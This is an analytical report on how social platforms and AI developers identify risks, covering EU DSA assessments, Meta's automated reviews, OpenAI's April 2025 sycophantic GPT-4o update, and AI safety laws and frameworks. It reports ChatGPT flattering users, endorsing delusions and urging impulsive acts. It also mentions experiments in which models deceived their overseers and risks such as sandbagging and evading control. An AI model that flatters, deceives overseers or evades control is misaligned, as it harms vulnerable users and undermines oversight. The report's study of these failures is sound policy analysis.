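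The 2026 reports add more risks. Scott and Jahangir found that Snapchat had added two, the use of its service by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Both closely match what the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, expects under its July 2025 guidelines on minors. Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide or self-harm. More than a year earlier, Jackson had mentioned teenagers confiding in chatbots "with tragic results".

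Other people had already noticed these risks before the companies listed them. Listing them is still useful because the companies must now assess them and auditors can check what they do. X's case shows that the wording matters a lot. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though it was under investigation at the time over sexual images generated by its own chatbot, Grok.

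None of this proves that the assessments found nothing. Bernard cautioned that a risk may be new to a report without being new to the platform, and that omissions are just as hard to interpret. Companies also have a reason to keep their best findings out of these documents, because a regulator can use a frank report to build a case, much as an injured customer can use an internal study in court. When the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of the 2024 Romanian election, it cited the company's own risk assessments.

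Outsiders can also put a risk on record through an annual overview by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators. The overview includes risks that platforms did not identify if several independent experts corroborate them. It quotes a warning from Save the Children Denmark about a risk that "may currently be overlooked": platforms now build in AI tools by default, so children may come across software that can manipulate intimate images even if they were not looking for it. Other groups told the board that individually harmless design features can cause harm in combination. But the board does not yet say which safeguards work, and it states that nothing in its report is guidance on complying with Articles 34 and 35, so its warnings do not oblige anyone to act.

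### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced the most relevant test so far of the duty to search, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user has watched. The Commission said that someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image can get an endless stream of them that damages their mental health. It provisionally found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough to reduce it.

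Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that rabbit holes can cause harm even if every video follows TikTok's rules. Facebook faced a similar difficulty with Stop the Steal, because most of the posts broke no rule individually. Under the Digital Services Act, however, a platform can't dismiss a harm just because no policy covers it.

TikTok had listed the risk in its 2025 assessment as "Concentrated Content" and described software that tries to avoid recommending a series of similar videos. But it did not rate the risk separately. It rated a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also included excessive use and dangerous challenges. TikTok rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as "likely", and lowered the overall rating from medium-high to medium after accounting for safeguards.

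The lower rating was based partly on the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objected that the software for spreading out similar videos works on videos that break no rule. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a lonely teenager a fifth permitted video about loneliness. A useful measure would record how often and for how long users see sequences of similar videos. TikTok's report contains little information about this and doesn't specify how much repetition the company tolerates.

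TikTok seems to have used a count from ordinary enforcement when it needed to measure something else, which is a good example of familiar metrics obscuring a less familiar harm. This does not show that enforcement took researchers away from the problem, because nobody outside TikTok knows how many researchers it had. The Act did give the Commission grounds to demand a better study, though the findings are preliminary and TikTok can contest them.

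Some of the European Commission's other enforcement doesn't require Meta to find out anything new. In its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the remedy was easier forms for reporting posts and appealing decisions, which are worthwhile improvements for users.

### The FTC order and Meta's automated reviews

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken an earlier promise about privacy. The case followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Under a 20-year order that came with the settlement, the company must review the risks to users' privacy and record its safeguards before it introduces or changes any product, service or practice. The order also requires a privacy committee on the board, regular outside assessments,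 and certificates of compliance from Mark Zuckerberg, who could face criminal penalties if he knowingly signs a false one.

This is a legally binding launch gate. The order concerns privacy, but Meta's product reviews grew to cover other dangers, such as harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content. Supporters of mandates could fairly cite this as evidence that once a company has to review every product for one risk, it can more easily check for others.

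In May 2025 NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported on internal Meta documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would instead fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and requirements, and then confirm that it had met the requirements. A person could still review the project, but not by default. The documents suggested that Meta was considering automation even for reviews of AI safety and risks to young people.

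Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. This division of labour is sensible in principle, because automating routine cases can give experts more time for unfamiliar ones.

Whether automation gives expert reviewers more time for unfamiliar risks depends on how many reviewers are left. Suppose ten reviewers share 1,000 product changes a month, or 100 each. If software handles 900 of them, each reviewer has ten and can think about them properly. If the company then dismisses nine reviewers, the remaining one has 100 again. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Michel Protti, the executive in charge of privacy and compliance, told staff that automation had reduced the need for them. Without figures for the remaining reviewers and their caseloads,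 an outsider can't tell whether unfamiliar risks now get more attention or less.

The sorting is a harder problem because a questionnaire covers only dangers its writers have already thought of, so a product with an unfamiliar risk may receive reassuring answers to every question. The system could then send complicated cases to human reviewers but miss novel ones. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that earlier self-assessments had sometimes turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. He added that companies don't mainly judge product managers and engineers on privacy. Meta's audits could catch unfamiliar risks if the auditors look for problems the questionnaire doesn't cover.

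NPR did not identify a harmful product that the new system had let through, and human reviewers also miss things. The episode also differs from the usual account of crowding out. Meta said in early 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, and it was now trying to make compliance cheaper and faster. The FTC order ensured that the review would continue, but not that a person would do it.

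### Research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that two current and two former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality products. The employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on young users' safety. They said Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects in 2021, soon after Frances Haugen leaked internal studies about teenagers. Researchers learned they could either involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might keep the results confidential, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal".

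One allegation concerned an interview with a family in Germany, in which a teenage boy told Meta's researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, said his boss ordered the deletion of the recording and all written records of the boy's account. Sattizahn and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee the day after the report appeared.

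Meta denied suppressing research, saying the claims rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues connected with its virtual-reality division, including youth safety and well-being. It also said that privacy laws require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

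The number of approved studies shows that research continued, but not how many proposals lawyers rejected or which questions and findings they removed from the studies they approved. The employees who provided the documents had a serious grievance and could choose what to disclose. A full list of proposals, with the changes lawyers made to each, would do much more to settle the dispute.

If the employees are right, this is the clearest case here of a legal function obstructing the search for harm. Allen mentioned the same reporting when describing how lawyers restricted what user researchers could ask. But the lawyers' alleged motive was to avoid creating evidence against the company, and enforcement had not used up the research budget. Parents and journalists had also worried for years about young children meeting adults in virtual worlds, and Meta's rules already set a minimum age, so the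 research would have shown how often a known risk led to harm.

### What happened to voluntary work

Meta's record in the United States suggests that compliance is not the main obstacle to good safety work, because the company cut back its moderation where the law required less of it. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. It also relaxed its rules on hateful language, particularly about immigrants and transgender people. It would stop scanning for less serious violations and rely on users to report them, but would still automatically detect violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

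Mistaken removals were a real problem for Meta, which estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. For the first quarter of 2025, it reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and violent content on Facebook had risen slightly. Zuckerberg had said openly that the company would catch "less bad stuff".

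Meta mostly cut enforcement of rules against well-known harms, so the episode provides little evidence about research to discover new risks. But it does show that a company can easily drop safety work that no law protects. Bernard noted that Meta had also disbanded its civil rights team, which had appeared in the previous year's EU risk report.

In its 2025 report to the EU, Meta wrote that it had assessed the risks before changing its rules and had adopted suitable safeguards. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, had said in April that the company announced the changes hastily and published nothing about any prior human-rights review. The Act obliged Meta to account for the change to a regulator, but outsiders cannot check that account from the published report. The report still listed fact-checking among Meta's safeguards for Europe,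 although Bernard found that the company gave it less emphasis than the year before.

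## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI described its release checks in some detail after an update went wrong in public, whereas outsiders can't see how Meta's automated reviews treat a new product. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea. It even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

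Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. A model should agree with correct claims, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorses something it ought to correct, qualify or resist.

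The April update led ChatGPT not only to flatter users but also to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers to prompts and making highly rated answers more likely. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. This model then scores the chatbot's answers. If people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, the preference model learns to predict that preference, and training makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users.

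OpenAI combines several scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that could happen. A user wants to put his savings into a doubtful business. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 on the thumbs score, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9.

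| Weight of main score / thumbs score | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the second set of weights, training favours the flattering answer, although nobody decided to reward flattery.

People don't always prefer flattery, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they often favoured agreement most when it was appropriate.

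But the results varied widely depending on who was choosing. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose creators recruited people from five countries to study diverse values. ChatGPT's thumbs-up data probably resembles the Chatbot Arena votes more closely, which makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible than the overall averages suggest.

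The Meta researchers also found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. OpenAI's update had changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### What researchers already knew

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, warned in 2021 that training on human approval could reward answers that merely look good. Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy in language models in 2022. The next year, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested five assistants for it, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

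In one test, the assistants commented on maths solutions, arguments and poems, sometimes after being told that the user liked, disliked or had written the text. Their comments were more positive when the user liked a text and more negative when the user disliked it. In another test, the assistants answered questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27%, while GPT-4 was affected least.

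They also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

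The researchers published their tests, and a partial remedy already existed. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes extra training on examples where a statement's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. On questions without a correct answer, the retrained models repeated the user's opinion up to 10% less often.

OpenAI could therefore have run a sycophancy test before April 2025, although the public tests might have caught only part of the problem. The feedback test measures unearned praise, but none of the four tests in the 2023 paper measures whether a model encourages an angry or impulsive user.

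### The checks before release

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no problem |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
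| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The safety tests could block a launch, but the company used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false information as fact) mainly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy and had not told its hands-on testers to look for it. Some of these testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

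OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying mirroring, in which a model imitates the user, and emotional reliance on chatbots. The risk was therefore familiar to the field and to OpenAI, but nobody had turned the research or the written principle into a test that a model had to pass before release.

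Managers then had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results. They launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The trial was weak evidence about flattery because thumbs-up data had helped both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to withdraw the update fully, which took about 24 hours. The company's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, called the company's early explanation "paper thin". OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts and the missing test only on 2 May,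 and did not say how many testers had objected or who had overruled them.

### From sycophancy to emotional reliance

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now stop a release. Indirect measurements or testers' judgement would be enough to block a launch, even if user trials looked good.

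OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published on 7 August, gave the first results. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Training on a score can improve the score more than the behaviour it is meant to measure, so the fall among real users is the more persuasive result.

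The April update came about 18 months after the paper by Sharma and colleagues, but OpenAI published a sycophancy score only a little over three months after the update. The earlier delay therefore seems to have had more to do with priorities than with technical difficulty.

OpenAI took longer to address emotional reliance, its term for signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In May the company admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus". In August it was still working out how to measure emotional dependency, partly because cases were rare.

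On 27 October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Staff first defined the harm and estimated how common it was. They then checked their definitions with outside experts, retrained the model and measured it again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. Clinicians who rated the same response agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so the results of even a careful test depend partly on who grades it.

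OpenAI also estimated the percentage of ChatGPT users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The last column multiplies those percentages by the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
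| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

Some people belong in more than one row, and OpenAI warned that the estimates might change considerably. They also don't establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. Still, the estimates show why a small trial judged by average satisfaction could miss serious harm.

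The new tests also exposed weaknesses in a model OpenAI had already released. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the August version of GPT-5 a score of 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, where 1 is perfect. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so the low scores don't reflect how the model performed in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI was already testing for sycophancy when it released the August version, and that test had not revealed how badly the model could handle a user with delusions.

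### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (July 2026) reported that their suit would bring chatbot sycophancy before a jury. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that records corporate misconduct, the plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

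More lawsuits followed in 2026. A man with bipolar disorder alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Another plaintiff argued that ChatGPT had broken California law by advising him on treatment (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In October, eight American states sued over the treatment of vulnerable users and children (Open Magazine, *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*).

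These are allegations, and most of the suits concern more than the four days in April. If the plaintiffs can produce the internal warnings, they will show that OpenAI knew about sycophancy well before the update and released the model anyway. That would suggest the cause was commercial pressure or poor leadership rather than ignorance of the risk.

### How OpenAI tests its models in 2026

OpenAI now simulates users who talk to a model at length about self-harm, their mental health or their attachment to the model. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, and OpenAI checks every reply from the model instead of only the last. These simulations address a problem with safeguards in long conversations that OpenAI had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*.

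In August 2026 the company updated ChatGPT's default models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a significant decline on one of these tests. The previous model had given acceptable replies about self-harm 96.7% of the time, but the new GPT-5.6 Sol did so 90.1% of the time, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. The version from May had done worse still, at 85.2%. OpenAI had deliberately made the test difficult.

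OpenAI released the model anyway because live trials had shown no increase in bad responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed. Measuring the harm itself is a clear improvement on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but rare harms are hard to detect in such trials. OpenAI did not say how many people took part. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, a trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 of them, too few to reveal anything but a very large change.

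OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the next major model had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. The August report has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still test for it internally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July) includes forecasts based on a simulated release, but they concern content that OpenAI already forbids.

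### Did the checklist blind OpenAI, or was it too short?

The testers' unease is the best evidence that the checklist led OpenAI to overlook the problem. They sensed something was wrong before the launch, but managers set their judgement aside because the formal results looked good. The tests that could block a launch also focused on malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

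Other facts suggest that the list of tests was too short. OpenAI had researchers working on closely related problems, and neither post-mortem indicates that routine testing had taken staff or money from them. Their findings did not affect the release because OpenAI had not made them part of the decision. Once OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance, the measured problems shrank considerably.

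The missing test is better evidence that the list of risks to test for was too short than that compliance work crowded out other safety work. But a short list doesn't fully explain the launch, because managers had a warning and chose to discount it. They gave more weight to a measure of popularity, which a company with no safety rules would also have collected. This part of the episode fits the view that competition and leadership matter most.

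After OpenAI added tests, managers still decided which results to trust when they conflicted. In April 2025 they trusted a user trial over their testers, and in August 2026 they trusted a user trial over a formal test that OpenAI had added to its list.

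## Risk lists in AI safety laws and company frameworks

OpenAI began testing models for sycophancy before release only after a bad update showed that its list of risks had left it out. Lawmakers now decide some of what such lists must contain. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has published a code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. The leading developers had already listed risks in their own frontier safety frameworks.

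### Four legal texts

California's governor signed SB 53, the first such AI safety law in the United States, on 29 September 2025 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed a rewritten version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

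The EU's code is voluntary and offers developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter is meant for the most advanced models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the regulator that it complies by other means.

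| Text | Risks it names | Main duties | When it applies | Duty to look for other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human supervision; a model evading control | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | None |
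| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, but with a more detailed framework and 72 hours to report incidents | 1 January 2027 | None for companies; a state office can recommend changes to the law each year from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | None for companies; a state agency can recommend changes to the law each year from 2029 |
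| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Assess and reduce risks before release; give outside evaluators access; report to the EU's AI Office, with 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement due from August 2026 | Yes |

### A closed list in three states

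Under the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves one of the three kinds of conduct in the table and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

Sycophancy would fail both tests. If a flattering chatbot contributed to serious harm to 100 people over a year, each alone at home, that would be 100 incidents with one victim each. Flattery also isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. A developer could ignore the problem and still comply with SB 53, although an injured user might sue under other laws.

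The definition does leave some room for unfamiliar risks, because "evading the control" of a developer or user is a broad description, and a model might do it in ways that nobody has thought of. A researcher who found a new cause of misalignment could therefore argue that it belongs in the company's assessment. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to look for such causes. A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, its cybersecurity and its response to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year, but only has to update it "as appropriate".

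California also reviews its law every year, starting by January 2027. The review covers the definitions of the models and developers to which the law applies, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois require more open-ended reports. The New York State Senate's bill (2026) requires a new office in the state's financial regulator to report each year on relevant developments and recommend any changes to the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the state's emergency management agency a similar duty. Officials could use these reports to propose adding a new risk, but legislators would still have to amend the law.

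The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions virtually identical and the result a de facto national standard. This saves companies much duplicated work, but it also means that a risk missing from one state's list is missing from all three. New York's financial regulator might eventually go further, since it has broad rulemaking powers, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

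### How the EU code deals with a risk it doesn't name

Signatories of the EU code must always assess its four named risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires them to look for others, using this procedure:

1. Staff draw up a list of risks that the model could cause, based on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and non-human welfare.
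2. In compiling the list, they take account of outside evidence, which can come from research papers, forecasts or interviews with experts and ordinary users. They also consider incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has told them.
3. They analyse each candidate. To be "systemic", a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Staff also consider where it might come from, with the help of a list of 37 possible sources, such as a model's ability to deceive or a tendency to collude with other models.
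4. They decide which candidates are systemic, and add these to the four named risks.
5. For every risk on the final list, they write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must finish before the model goes on the market.

Sycophancy would be more likely to be considered here than in California, because public mental health is one of the examples in the first step. But staff could still drop it at the third step by arguing that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, since researchers had found sycophancy in much weaker ones by 2023. A colleague might reply that sycophancy is much more dangerous in a more persuasive model with a long memory. The company itself decides, at least at first, whether to drop the risk.

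The company then has to describe the process to the AI Office. The code requires a justification of the risks the company identified, but doesn't expressly require a reason for each one it rejected. The public may see only a summary. So although a company must search for risks, one that searches half-heartedly and finds nothing can produce much the same paperwork as one that searches well.

Each new entry also needs its own scenarios, tests and estimates, and may have to pass an acceptance decision that could delay the launch. Managers who want to release a model soon therefore have a reason to keep the list at four. The duty to search for other risks counteracts this incentive, but how strongly depends on how closely the AI Office reads the reports.

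Two other provisions are more helpful to researchers. Signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations. The tests are tied to risks the company has already identified, but an odd result could still lead staff to a new one, since they must keep assessing the model after release. The code also allows for risks that are hard to measure. A company must set measurable levels of danger for the four named risks, but it may use different criteria for any other risk if such levels don't suit.

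In a statement issued with the code, the experts who chaired its drafting complained that the AI Office's staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They proposed creating a separate foresight unit and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. The chairs had worked with the office for nine months, and their statement is one of the clearest first-hand descriptions of crowding out, in this case at a public regulator rather than a company. But they were also asking for a bigger budget, and the deadlines may have been only a temporary obstacle because the office was still new and short of staff.

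### From "unknown unknowns" to research categories

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI said the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to keep running a process to find "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

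The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two lists. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these capabilities and requires safeguards before launching a model that reaches a set level. The research categories are risks that OpenAI wants to understand better but that don't yet trigger such requirements. They include long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and undermining safeguards.

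Under OpenAI's framework, a risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category. It must have a plausible way to cause harm, the harm must be severe, the harm must be immediate or irreparable, AI must make possible something that wasn't possible before, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The last criterion makes sense for deciding whether to launch a model, because a team can't enforce a limit it can't test. But a newly discovered risk will usually lack a good test, so it starts as a research category at best, and someone has to fund the work to make it measurable.

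The second list could help discovery research by giving a half-understood risk an official place and a reason for funding. But risks could also stay on it without being acted on. Which happens depends on whether risks ever move from one list to the other and how long that takes.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said that it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The company had tested for this risk before launch, but the change made it largely a matter of policy enforcement. Three months later the EU published its code, which names harmful manipulation as one of four risks. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for the European market even though its own framework no longer covers persuasion.

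Anthropic also separates risks with firm thresholds from risks under study. During 2025 its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and put cyber operations on a list for further investigation. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around regular risk reports that discuss threats, capabilities and safeguards together. Staff can describe a new danger that has no threshold yet in these reports, but the company decides whether to include it.

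Google DeepMind staff add a risk by asking how a model could cause severe harm in a high-risk field, then working out the minimum capability it would need. That minimum becomes a "critical capability level". The company added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers, in February 2025 and harmful manipulation that September. The method can uncover a new way a model could cause severe harm, but only in a field that someone has chosen to examine.

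State law has made all these lists harder to change quietly, because a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### How loss of control reached the lists

The possibility that a model might undermine human control shows how a risk can pass from research into company frameworks and then into law.

| Date | Step |
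|---|---|
| 2015 | Nate Soares and colleagues publish *Corrigibility*, which argues that an AI system may have reasons to resist correction or shutdown |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy includes tests for autonomous replication |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework tracks model autonomy |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act, whose preamble mentions problems of control |
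| December 2024 | Experiments by Apollo Research, and by Anthropic with Redwood Research, show models deceiving their overseers in artificial settings |
| February to April 2025 | Google DeepMind adds deceptive alignment to its framework, and OpenAI makes undermining safeguards a research category |
| July 2025 | The EU code names loss of control |
| September 2025 | California names evasion of control in SB 53 |

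Theorists had discussed the problem for years before any company listed it, and companies listed it before any legislature did. Companies also listed it before the experiments of December 2024, so a framework can include a danger while the evidence for it is still mostly theoretical. The lists changed within months of those experiments.

The companies had chosen to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy by the end of 2023, so lawmakers can't have caused that focus. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. The law made it a duty to address risks the companies already listed. This may make the list harder to extend, but SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so it is too soon to tell.

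Loss of control is also a favourable example, because it had committed advocates inside the companies and staff could describe much of it as a capability and test for it. Sycophancy had less of both advantages. Researchers demonstrated it in 2022 and OpenAI made it part of its release checks in 2025, but the three state laws still don't name it.

Even a listed risk can be defined narrowly. In all three states, a developer must report an incident in which a model deceives it to subvert its controls, even if no one is hurt. But the incident must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This exception spares researchers from reporting every successful experiment, though it also means the state may not learn of the earliest warnings.

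### What the frameworks tend to miss

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compared AI developers' methods with established safety standards. They found that company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and, to a lesser extent, on what it tends to do. The frameworks give less systematic attention to how people use a model, which tools it can reach and what other systems it is connected to. For example, a product that only answers questions and one that can send money could contain the same model and pass the same capability tests.

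They also warned, citing earlier work, that a catalogue of risks can look complete when it isn't. Databases of past incidents don't solve this, because they depend largely on voluntary reports. They therefore contain the events that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or most serious.

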